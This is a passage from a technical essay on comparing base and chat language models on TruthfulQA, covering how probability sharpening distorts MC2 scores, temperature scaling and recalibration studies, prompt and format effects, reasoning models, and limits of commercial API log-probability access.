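Li and colleagues listed four or five options in the prompt, asked the model to repeat the correct one, and generated the reply almost deterministically. Their score did not use the probabilities of the reference answers, and sharper probabilities would have had little effect on it, so the fall can't be an artefact of the kind that affects MC2.

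The method depends on the model following the instruction. The base models repeated one of the options between 91.8% and 100% of the time, but the paper's table of these rates covers only base models. Training on open-ended conversation could have made the models less likely to repeat an option exactly, which would lower their accuracy even if they still favoured the same answers. A sample reply shows another difficulty. Asked whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a false one.

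The training data could also have caused a real loss of truthfulness. A language model wrote the responses in HH, so the preferred ones may contain false claims that the models learned during SFT. Li and colleagues estimated the influence of individual training examples and found that a few seemed to drive most of the change in truthfulness during SFT of the largest Pythia model.

The models' output also became more predictable as they became less accurate. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of the text each model generated from toxicity-test prompts. For Llama 7B, it fell from 6.38 in the base model to 6.10 after SFT, and then to 5.72 with PPO or 5.94 with DPO. The other three models followed the same pattern. Greater confidence therefore doesn't show that a model has become more truthful, although the accuracy and perplexity measurements used different prompts.

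The conflict with Tülu 3 may be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues compared each model with its base version and traced most of the damage to SFT, whereas the Tülu 3 figures start after SFT. Tülu 3 could have lost truthfulness during SFT without the tables showing it, and DPO could then have recovered some or all of the loss. The studies also differ in model age, data quality and scoring method. We can't infer from either result what preference fine-tuning does to truthfulness in general.

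### Dividing a gain between order and sharpness

Even if we knew exactly how training had changed a model, we could not always say how much of its MC2 gain came from each change. On the three two-answer questions used earlier, a base model gives the true answers shares of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.567. Suppose training raises the third share to 0.6, so that the true answer ranks first on every question, and also multiplies all the log-odds by 2.5. The shares become 0.893, 0.734 and 0.734, which average 0.787, so MC2 rises by 22 points.

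If we apply the reordering first, the average rises from 0.567 to 0.633, so reordering accounts for 6.7 points of the gain and sharpening for the other 15.3. If we sharpen first, the average rises to 0.631, so sharpening accounts for 6.4 points and reordering for the other 15.6. Reordering adds more after sharpening because it then moves the true share on the third question from 0.266 to 0.734 instead of from 0.4 to 0.6.

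Neither calculation is more correct than the other. Of the 22 points, 8.9 appear only when both changes happen together. Averaging the two calculations would give 11.1 points to reordering and 10.9 to sharpening, but that is only a convention for dividing the 8.9 points.

We know the factor of 2.5 here only because we chose it. With a real model, an evaluator sees only the shares before and after training, and the log-odds will have changed by a different amount on every question. If a true answer's share rises from 0.7 to 0.893, general sharpening could be responsible, or training could have favoured that particular answer because it is true, and the score for that question is the same either way.

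Sharpening can also hide an improvement. Suppose another base model prefers the myth on all three questions and gives the true answers shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Training again raises one share from 0.4 to 0.6 and multiplies the log-odds by 2.5.

| Change to the base model | Truth leads on two questions at first | Truth leads on none at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.367 |
| New order only | 0.633 | 0.433 |
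| Sharpening only | 0.631 | 0.213 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.369 |

Both models now assign more probability to the truth than to the myth on one more question than before. MC2 rises by 22 points for the model that already did well, but by only 0.2 points for the model that gave the myths more probability, because sharpening almost cancels its improvement. If the sharpening factor were 3 instead of 2.5, the second model's score would fall to 0.358, below where it started, even though its answers had improved.

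Because the distortion has no fixed direction, we can't correct for it by taking a standard number of points off every chat model's score.

### Could sharpening alone explain the Tülu 3 result?

Sharpening could produce a gain as large as the smaller Tülu model's. For example, shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 average 0.467, close to that model's MC2 after SFT. Multiplying the log-odds by 4 raises the average to 0.558, close to its score after DPO, without changing how the answers rank.

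But a real improvement could produce the same MC2 scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which happened. Shares of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 also average 0.467. If training raises the 0.4 to 0.68 and changes nothing else, the average becomes 0.56. The model now ranks the truth first on two questions instead of one, without any general sharpening. Real TruthfulQA questions have longer lists of answers, and a factor of 4 is large, so the example doesn't make sharpening the more likely explanation.

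An evaluator could narrow this down by matching the sharpness of the SFT and DPO models before comparing them, or by computing MC2 at several temperatures. No published study appears to have done either. Sun varied the temperature only for generating answers. A temperature of 0.3 changed the judged score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by one point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to +3.5. That experiment changed how the software picked each token but not the probabilities of the reference answers, so it doesn't show how temperature affects MC2.

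Lambert and colleagues released the necessary materials, namely the SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 and evaluation software that records a model's predictions and confidence on each question.

### What a pair of MC1 and MC2 scores can show

If MC1 changes, the order of the answers must have changed on at least some questions, so a uniform change of temperature can't be the only cause. MC1 is therefore useful evidence about Alpaca, and it would have been useful for Tülu 3 too.

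A better MC1 score doesn't prove that the model has become more truthful, since training that rewards style can also reorder the answers. The standard prompt may add to the problem. Hu and colleagues reproduce it, and it contains six worked examples. One asks for the square root of a banana and answers "I have no comment". The same evasive reply appears in many of the reference lists, and training could make a model more likely to copy it from the prompt.

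If MC2 rises and MC1 stays level, sharpening is a plausible cause, but not the only one. MC1 may stay level because new correct answers offset new mistakes. A true answer may also gain probability without overtaking the most probable false one, which could be a real improvement that MC1 cannot detect. Finally, MC1 includes only one correct answer per question, so it misses changes among the paraphrases that MC2 counts.

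The relative sizes of the changes in MC1 and MC2 don't show how much of the gain is truthfulness either. In the examples with three questions, MC1, the share of questions on which the truth ranks first, rises by 33 points for both models, while MC2 rises by 22 points for one and 0.2 for the other. Sharpening may have hidden most of the gain when MC1 changes a lot and MC2 changes little, and it may still have contributed a lot when both change a lot.

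Small changes may also be due to chance. Sun gives a 95% interval of 57.8% to 64.4% for a judged score of 61.1% on all 817 questions. Testing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but a difference of about one point, like the one F2 made to MC2, is still hard to tell from noise. Chance is unlikely to explain the rises of 9 and 12 points after DPO in Tülu 3, but their cause is still uncertain.

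## Can rescaling the probabilities repair the score?

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for an overconfident model. An evaluator uses questions with known answers to find the temperature that best fits the model's confidence to its accuracy, then applies that temperature to the model's probabilities on new questions. If this worked for TruthfulQA, evaluators could remove a chat model's extra sharpness before comparing its MC2 score with the base model's.

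### Fitting one number

The temperature is usually chosen to minimise the log score of the correct options, as He and colleagues describe. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) minimises ECE instead. The two methods can give different temperatures. In the 200 two-option answers used earlier to explain ECE, the model is right on 70 of the 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.9, and on 60 of the 100 it gives with confidence 0.6. For these answers, the log score is best at a temperature of about 2.4, and ECE is best at 2.6. Both temperatures bring the first group's confidence close to 0.70, but because the same temperature applies to every answer, they also lower the second group's from 0.60, which was exactly right, to 0.54.

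Rescaling the final answer log-probabilities with a temperature keeps the answers in the same order, so it changes MC2 but not MC1. Rescaling each token's probabilities instead can change MC1 too. In the earlier examples, a temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes the sharpening by a factor of 2.5. It lowers MC2 from 0.631 to 0.567 on the three two-answer questions and raises it from 0.35 to 0.60 on the question with three true paraphrases.

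### Evidence that it works

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless. It looked badly miscalibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on all three evaluations they tried. They point to a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. However, Kadavath and colleagues call their test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

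More recent chat models seem to need larger corrections. Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into a four-option test and fitted temperatures on 1,000 questions that they kept separate from their main experiment. The best temperatures were 4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B, with ECEs of 0.046 and 0.049 after scaling. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 0.99 to 0.76, 4.1 lowers it to 0.57, and 5.1 to 0.50. The questions and fitting methods differed between the two studies, so heavier training may not be the only reason for the higher temperatures.

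### Matching the base model

He et al. wanted a method that would work with only five labelled examples per task. Five examples are too few to estimate accuracy. If the chat model happens to get all five right, the log score keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero, so fitting the temperature would make an already overconfident model even more confident.

Their solution is to use the base model as the target. They choose the temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities for the answer letters and the chat model's rescaled ones. The five examples can be ordered in 120 ways, and each order makes one prompt. The fit uses only the last question in each prompt, because base models are best calibrated after seeing the other four questions with their answers. It does not use the correct answer to that last question.

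They tested this on Llama-2-Chat 70B, and it was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. Their results for the 57 MMLU subjects vary more. The averages below give each subject equal weight.

| Temperature | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | – |
| Fitted to five labelled examples | 0.150 | 23 |
| Fixed at 2.5 | 0.112 | 15 |
| Matched to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

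The fixed temperature did well on average because the chat model was usually overconfident, but it worsened calibration where it was already good. On jurisprudence, ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 with the fixed temperature and to 0.15 with the matched one. On moral scenarios, where the model was worst calibrated, both temperatures halved ECE to about 0.18. He et al. conclude that the best temperature may differ greatly between tasks. Their own method also requires the base model's weights, and it can calibrate the chat model only as well as the base model is calibrated.

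### When the probabilities have collapsed

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that open models from five providers gave to answer letters on four multiple-choice tests. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, although the Mistral models did not. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same concentration, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probabilities more widely. Müller and colleagues argue that rescaling can't recover information that the scores no longer contain. Rescaling needs scores that still rank more reliable answers above less reliable ones.

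Probabilities near 1 can still contain information about which answers are right. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9999 when it is often wrong and 0.99999999 when it is nearly always right. On a calibration plot both look like certainty, but a temperature of 10 turns them into 0.72 and 0.86. GPT-4o needed a temperature of 4.1, yet its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. Rescaling fails completely only if the gap between the options' log-probabilities is the same for right and wrong answers. It can then move every confidence to the model's average accuracy, and Müller and colleagues warn that the low ECE of such scores can hide the collapse.

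Confidence that a model states in words can need even more extreme correction. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which studies when a model should decline to answer, reports a best temperature of about 47.9 on medical exam questions for a model trained with verifiable rewards. Scaling squeezed the model's stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62. The paper concludes that decisions about when to decline improve if the model's confidence ranks answers better, but not necessarily if it is only better calibrated.

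### Retraining the model

Unlike a temperature, further training can change each answer separately. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained finished chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, a school science test and MMLU. The simplest version, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model only to make the correct letter more probable.

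Xiao and colleagues tested four models, including the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model discussed above, on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a separate science test. They describe Vicuna as an RLHF model, although its developers trained it only with SFT. The table shows ECE on the top answer.

| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | CFT | ARC: before | Temperature | CFT |
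|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On questions from the same sources, CFT did better than temperature scaling for all four models, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points. Performance on preference benchmarks changed little. On ARC, the temperature transferred well for Vicuna but hardly helped OLMo 2.

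The ranking of the methods changes when we calculate the error over every option. On questions from the same sources, temperature scaling gave a lower error than CFT for all four models, for example 0.036 against 0.080 for OLMo 2. On ARC, CFT gave the lower error for three of the four. These results are more relevant to MC2 than the ones in the table, because MC2 depends on the probability of every listed answer. They show no clear advantage for CFT.

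Training on answer letters improved calibration in Xiao and colleagues' study, but He and colleagues found that it made a base model overconfident. He and colleagues trained on an easy task that was unlike the test. Xiao and colleagues started with overconfident models and trained them on exam questions that they often got wrong. The training loss is the log score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it would first push such a model towards less extreme probabilities. This could explain the different results, though neither study tests it directly.

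Xiao and colleagues distinguish two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below that accuracy, in the calibratable regime, calibration can improve without reducing accuracy. Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, the two goals conflict. Xiao and colleagues place ordinary preference-tuned models in the calibratable regime because CFT improved both calibration and accuracy.

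They reached the second regime by training on the text of the questions as well as the answers, and they added a calibration penalty to limit the damage. Each round of training sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and pushes the model's top probability towards that accuracy. With the penalty, Tülu's accuracy on questions from the same sources rose from 62% to 83%. Its ECE was 0.090, which was worse than with CFT but less than half the original error. Its accuracy on ARC rose by less than 2 points, so most of the gain was specific to the training sources. In a separate test, training without the penalty gave 90% accuracy and poor calibration, while training on the penalty alone produced random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

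The boundary between the regimes is less strict than it sounds, because a model of any accuracy can reach zero top-answer ECE by giving every top answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The distinction describes what training can achieve in practice, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) combines the two approaches by adjusting the calibration parameters and the model together, with one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

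### What a repaired MC2 would measure

These results all come from questions with one correct answer, and nearly all use the probabilities of answer letters. MC2 uses the probabilities of whole sentences, whose logs can be much further apart, so a temperature fitted to letters need not suit it. In the invented Disney list, a temperature of 2.5 would raise the score from 0.29 to 0.45, but the most probable answer would still be that Disney's body is frozen. The score would rise only because flattening the probabilities moves it towards 0.50, the share of true answers in the list.

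We could fit a temperature to the sentences themselves, but several true paraphrases make the target unclear. If three of four listed answers are true, their shares can't each equal the probability that the answer is true, because the shares must sum to 1. We could instead choose the temperature that maximizes the log score of the true answers as a group. On the earlier question, with three true paraphrases at 0.2 each and a myth at 0.4, that score improves however far we raise the temperature, and the rescaled MC2 approaches 0.75, the proportion of true answers in the list. Combining paraphrases into claims before fitting would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which answers make the same claim.

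Base models may also be poorly calibrated on MC2. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt showed lettered options. They would not expect this if a model couldn't see the options, because an answer such as "Washington" would compete for probability with longer versions of the same answer. MC2 hides the options, so rescaling a fine-tuned model's probabilities to match the base model's may not calibrate them.

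Matching a chat model to its base model can still put their scores on a similar scale, but it doesn't make either score a measure of belief, since the base model's probabilities describe what a writer would probably say next. It can also remove real improvement. In the earlier example, training sharpened a model by a factor of 2.5 and moved the truth ahead of the myth on one of three questions. Undoing only the sharpening would leave an MC2 of 0.633, compared with 0.567 for the base model. But fitting the temperature to match the base model on those same three questions gives a value of about 3.8, which lowers MC2 to 0.590. The fitted temperature is too high because it also compensates for the corrected answer, and about two thirds of the real gain disappears. Fitting on separate questions, where the two models mostly agree about the answers, would reduce this error.

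Fitting the temperature on separate questions is even more important if the fit uses correct answers. An evaluator who chose the temperature that maximised MC2 on TruthfulQA could raise the score of a model that is usually right by sharpening its probabilities. Fitting for calibration is less open to abuse, but the temperature would still depend on how often the model was right on the questions used to score it. If a model gave every two-answer question the same confidence and was right on fewer than half, the log score would keep improving as the temperature rose, and every question's score would approach 0.5. Retraining on TruthfulQA's 817 questions could teach the model the answers, which a single temperature can't store.

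## How can base and chat models be compared fairly?

A comparison is fair if the models differ only in what we want to measure. For a base model and its chat version, we could equalise the input text, how well the format suits each model, the sharpness of their probabilities, or the conditions in which people use them, but these aims conflict. Giving both models the same plain prompt omits the role markers the chat model was trained with, while adding the chat model's template makes the inputs differ. Rescaling the chat model's probabilities to match the base model's makes the scores easier to compare, but no user talks to the rescaled model. People also rarely question a base model directly, so an evaluator who wants realistic conditions has to invent them.

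| What is equal | Typical set-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The same plain prompt for both models | How did training change the probabilities of these sentences in this context? |
| Suitability of the format | Worked examples for the base model, chat template for the chat model | Which answers does each model rank highest when the format suits it? |
| Sharpness | Each model rescaled with its own temperature | How much do the probabilities reveal about which answers are true? |
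| Conditions of use | Written replies at normal settings | How often does the model tell users something true? |

None of these set-ups measures knowledge directly. If a model ranks the true answer first under one reasonable prompt and a myth first under another, it may have learned the fact but not produce it reliably. To test what a model knows, researchers should therefore try several prompts and look at its best results. If they want to test what it tells users, they should keep to the format users' messages arrive in, even if another format gives better answers.

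### Prompts and answer styles

A base model needs some sign that it should answer a question, such as worked examples. He and colleagues found that these examples also remove much of a base model's underconfidence on multiple-choice tests answered by letter. But examples can teach more than the format, so Lin and colleagues used none from TruthfulQA. An evaluator can reduce this risk by taking the examples from ordinary trivia and giving the same ones to the chat model.

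The chat template had a small average effect on ECE in the six newer model pairs discussed earlier. The first words of the reply can matter much more. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight chat models on 14 multiple-choice tests, reading the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. They then repeated the tests with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" already placed at the start of the model's reply, so that its next token had to follow them.

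Prefilling raised average accuracy for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, going from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU. Adding a prompt instruction to answer only with one of the options raised that model's score nearly as much, to 70.2%, but instructions were less reliable for the other models. Prefilling also failed in some cases, such as Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, where Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

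The gains arise because chat models often don't begin a reply with a letter. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid letter on 9.5% of MMLU questions without the opening and on 99.3% with it. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". The opening also improved calibration, reducing the same model's error on MMLU from 0.206 to 0.129 on a variant of ECE. This drop of 0.077 is not much smaller than the 0.10 gap between the ECEs of the model's base and chat versions in the comparison described earlier, although the two studies measured error differently.

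Cappelletti and colleagues tested no base models, but their result matters for comparing base and chat models. A base model's prompt usually ends with "Answer:", which serves as the opening of its reply. An evaluator who gives the base model this opening but leaves the chat model to begin its own reply treats the two unequally, which may explain part of the difference in their scores.

MC2 has a similar problem because its calculation stops at the last token of a reference answer, so it measures how likely a reply is to begin with those words. The probability of a short answer therefore includes that of every longer reply that starts the same way, even one that goes on to contradict it. Adding the probability of the token that ends the reply would fix this, but it would also favour models that write short replies.

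The wording of the question also matters. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected 12 replies to each question, either all to one wording or two to each of six paraphrases, and measured how much the replies varied in meaning. They call the result calibration, but they report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with less uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being no better than guessing.

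| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 87.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 83.6 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the base model's results but raised the chat model's by 4 to 5 points, closing about half of the gap between them. With one wording instead of six, the chat model would have looked worse at recognising its own errors. Part of the original gap may come from the sharpness of the chat model's output distribution. Both models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and if the chat model gave the same reply all 12 times, the test had no variation to estimate its uncertainty from.

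Cox and colleagues also conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, because changes in wording account for a larger share of the variation in its replies. With two wordings on TriviaQA, the share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. This evidence is weaker because their formula assigns 50% to any question on which all the replies are identical, so a sharper model that repeats itself more often could score higher for that reason alone. With six wordings, where a model that ignored wording would also be expected to score 50%, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point.

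Reference answers may also be written in a different style from the chat model's. Suppose that, of the probability a base model gives to the listed answers, 0.6 goes to a true answer written as a fragment and 0.4 to a myth written as a full sentence. If chat training makes full sentences five times as probable relative to fragments, the true answer's share falls to 0.23. If the two forms were swapped, it would rise to 0.88. An evaluator can reduce this effect by rewriting the answers in the same form, or by supplying an opening that every listed answer can complete, such as "Walt Disney's body was". Both remedies change the benchmark, so the new scores can't be compared with published ones.

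### Alternatives to MC2

Several other measures avoid at least one of MC2's weaknesses.

| Measure | What it holds constant | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | Any uniform change in sharpness | How close the answers were, and all but one true answer |
| Binary choice | The number of options and, where possible, their length and format | Other wordings of the truth and other myths |
| Rank of each correct token | The sharpness of each next-token distribution | A direct comparison between truth and myth |
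| Proper score after recalibration | Sharpness, if one temperature is enough to correct it | Simplicity, since it needs separate questions to fit the temperature |
| Judged replies | The conditions in which users receive answers | Alternatives the model didn't write, and independence from the judge |

MC1 is the easiest to add, because it uses the same kind of log-probabilities as MC2, but it is still sensitive to length and style.

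TruthfulQA's creators designed the binary version to remove the shortcut mentioned earlier in connection with GPT-4. Evaluators now often show a model all of MC1's options together, which lets it pick the odd one out by avoiding paraphrases of the same myth. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* credits Alex Turner with analysing this shortcut. The binary version shows one correct and one incorrect answer. The creators chose the incorrect answers by hand to express the misconception each question targets, and kept the two answers similar in length and format where they could.

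Across the models the creators tested, scores on the binary version correlate very highly with MC1 scores. Nearly all the models scored higher on the binary version, and none did much worse. The creators reason that if extra options helped models find the right answer, capable models would have done better with the longer lists. They conclude that past results are probably valid.

The high correlation is good evidence that the shortcut did not reorder the models much. It would also be high if the shortcut helped every model equally, so it doesn't show that models weren't using the shortcut. The higher binary scores are weaker evidence that they weren't, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 52% with five options and 70% with two. If the odd-one-out shortcut doubled its success rate on five-option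 guesses, the model would score 64%, which is still below its binary score.

The shortcut can't affect MC2 in its original form, since the model never sees the other answers. The binary pairs could still make a better probability test. Each pair has one true and one false answer, so no paraphrases divide the probability, and matching the lengths removes much of the advantage of short myths. An evaluator could report the average share of probability given to the true answer, along with the proportion of questions where that share exceeds one half. Uniform sharpening would change the average but not the proportion. However, the creators were unsure whether base models improve with size on the binary version, so its results for base models need checking before it is used to compare base and chat models.

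If the evaluator labels the two options with letters, each question should appear with the options in both orders. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) found in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* that reordering the options in MMLU changed which models scored higher.

Sharma and colleagues propose avoiding answer options. Their software takes sentences from academic papers and cuts each one off before a technical term. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the next word should be "replay". The score is the correct token's rank among all tokens in the model's vocabulary, where 1 is the most probable. When a term has several tokens, the program supplies the correct earlier ones and averages the ranks. They recommend ranks for comparing base and chat models because ranks don't change with temperature.

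One study tested six pairs of base and chat models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on papers about artificial intelligence, physics, biology and economics. It compared perplexity and ranks from an automatic completion test with reference results from a similar test written by Claude. Perplexity tracked the reference results well among base models but was unreliable among chat models, where ranks from the automatic test still agreed with the reference. This fits the view that fine-tuning disturbs probabilities more than their order, but the comparison favoured ranks because the reference results were also ranks, while perplexity was calculated on different text and over every token in it. With only six models of each kind, one unusual model can change a correlation considerably.

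The base models generally ranked the missing terms higher than their chat versions did. The drop in rank was largest for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B declined less and occasionally improved. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a loss of knowledge, although they acknowledge that chat models are optimised for conversation rather than for completing text. A chat model may have retained a term but rank it lower because it favours a different kind of sentence. Comparing ranks doesn't correct for this difference in format, although it does correct for differences in the sharpness of the models' probability distributions.

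Token ranks also don't suit TruthfulQA very well. A model could give high ranks to the words in both the true answer and the myth, so the average rank of the true answer's words wouldn't show which answer the model scores higher. MC1 and MC3 already rank complete answers against each other, which is closer to what the benchmark is meant to test.

A proper scoring rule keeps more information than a ranking, but it penalises a chat model for overconfidence. The evaluator can correct for this by fitting a temperature to each model on separate questions, then computing the log score or Brier score on the test questions. If a chat model's answer log-probabilities are exactly 2.5 times its base model's, its fitted temperature will be 2.5 times as high, and the two models will have identical rescaled probabilities and scores. Any remaining difference must come from something other than uniform sharpening.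 Before fitting, the evaluator should combine paraphrases of the same claim, as explained above.

Judging written replies avoids the reference strings, because a person or a judge model can recognise a true claim in any wording. Base models often continue past their answer with another question, so the evaluator needs a consistent rule for where the answer ends. Judges can also usually tell a chat model's prose from a base model's, so hiding the models' names doesn't make the comparison blind. It would help to ask both models for short answers, or to have a program reduce each reply to its central claim before judging.

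Sampling temperature affects the comparison. One reply per question is enough at temperature zero, but at a temperature of 1 each reply is a random draw, so the evaluator needs several to estimate how often the model repeats a myth. Even when both models run at the same temperature, the chat model's distribution is still sharper than the base model's.

### Is sharpness part of a model's real behaviour?

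Someone could object that these corrections are unnecessary, because developers release a chat model with its probabilities uncorrected, and those probabilities determine what users read. For this reason, Liu and colleagues use "behaviour distribution" for a model's answer probabilities and "knowledge distribution" for the percentages it writes.

The objection is right about replies sampled from the model. Suppose a base model gives the truth a probability of 0.6 and a myth 0.4, while the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chat model's users will see the myth a quarter as often as the base model's users, even though both models rank the truth first. At temperature zero, both models would always give the true answer. How much sharpness affects users therefore depends on the temperature, and a sample of replies at that temperature measures the effect directly.

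MC2 doesn't measure a model's real behaviour, because the score depends on the probabilities of a few fixed sentences that the model might never write. Suppose a chat model answers the Disney question with a careful, accurate paragraph 98% of the time. The listed answers have a total probability of 0.1%, and the myths account for nine tenths of that. MC2 for the question is then 0.10, although almost every user gets a true answer. Conversely, the listed truths can have a higher total probability than the listed myths while the model's usual reply repeats the myth in words that aren't on the list. The probabilities of the listed sentences don't describe what users read in either case, so the argument from real behaviour is no reason to leave MC2 uncorrected.

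### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of an answer harder to define. If r is a piece of reasoning, then

p(answer | question) = sum over r of p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

MC2 appends each reference answer directly to the question, which skips the reasoning. If the probabilities are instead measured after one piece of reasoning, they often reflect only the answer that reasoning has already settled on. For example, if eight of ten sampled pieces of reasoning lead to the truth and two to a myth, each with a final probability of 0.99, the average probability of the truth is 0.79, even though every run looks almost certain. Getting this average requires sampling the reasoning repeatedly, and counting the final answers in those samples gives nearly the same result.

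Skipping the reasoning may not lose much on some tasks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to forecast events from news articles. A 32-billion-parameter model forced to answer before reasoning mostly gave the same answer, with the same confidence, as it did afterwards. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. This may not hold for TruthfulQA, where a model might begin with a popular myth and then correct itself. An evaluator can test this by running TruthfulQA with reasoning on and off.

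When a reasoning model is compared with a base model, its reasoning can be turned off or left on, and each choice is fair in a different way. Turning it off gives the two models similar amounts of computation before they answer. Leaving it on shows what users get, but any gain may come from the reasoning as well as from preference training. The reasoning text is also an imperfect guide to how the model reached its answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed pieces of evidence from the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. It is therefore safer to base a truthfulness score on the final answer alone.

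### Services that hide the probabilities

Calculating MC2 requires the log-probability of every token in a sentence the evaluator supplies. Anyone with a model's weights can compute these, but commercial services offer much less. For their opinion surveys, Liu and colleagues obtained log-probabilities for answer letters from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Access is more restricted for reasoning models. A user on OpenAI's developer forum states that OpenAI has not provided log-probabilities for any reasoning model since o1-preview (*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*).

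Later threads describe a partial return of log-probabilities. The user who opened *GPT-5.1/5.2* received them from those models after setting the reasoning effort to "none", but the list was empty when the output had to follow a fixed data structure. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user found that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position, while the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. These are users' reports rather than official documentation, and they do not cover OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

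In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini through an interface that accepts OpenAI-style requests. Someone replied to confirm that this interface did not yet support log-probabilities, but did not say whether Google's own interface does.

Even when a service returns log-probabilities, it returns them only for the text the model has just generated and a limited number of alternatives at each position. That is often enough for a letter test but not for MC2, because most of the words in a reference answer won't be in the generated text or among the alternatives.

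Evaluators may also be unable to change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a developer changes the temperature from its default, or changes either of two settings that restrict which tokens the model can sample. Reasoning is on by default, but developers can switch it off except at the two highest effort levels. An evaluator can therefore compare this model's answers with and without reasoning, but can't study how they change with temperature.

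Comparisons also require access to the base model. The families in the studies above, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, have public base and chat versions, but outside researchers have only the finished version of GPT-4. Developers can release a chat model's weights without releasing the base model, so evaluators have to check each release. Without the base model, researchers can still measure how truthful the chat model is, but not what fine-tuning changed. Substituting another developer's base model would mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of differences in data and size.

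### Sampling and stated confidence as substitutes

The earlier method of sampling replies and grouping them by meaning works for both base and chat models and needs no log-probabilities. The size of each group estimates how often the model makes a claim in any wording, which is more useful than the probability of one sentence.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If it gives the true answer 80% of the time, the share of true answers in ten replies has a standard error of about 0.13. If it repeats a myth 5% of the time, the myth will be absent from all ten replies in 60% of cases. These errors largely cancel over TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so ten replies per question give a good estimate of the benchmark average but a much less reliable one for any single question. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples instead of ten with GPT-3.5 and found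 no meaningful improvement in calibration.

Sampling can't reproduce MC2. In the invented Disney example, the four listed answers had a combined probability of about one in 42,000, so an evaluator would have to draw tens of thousands of replies to see even one of them.

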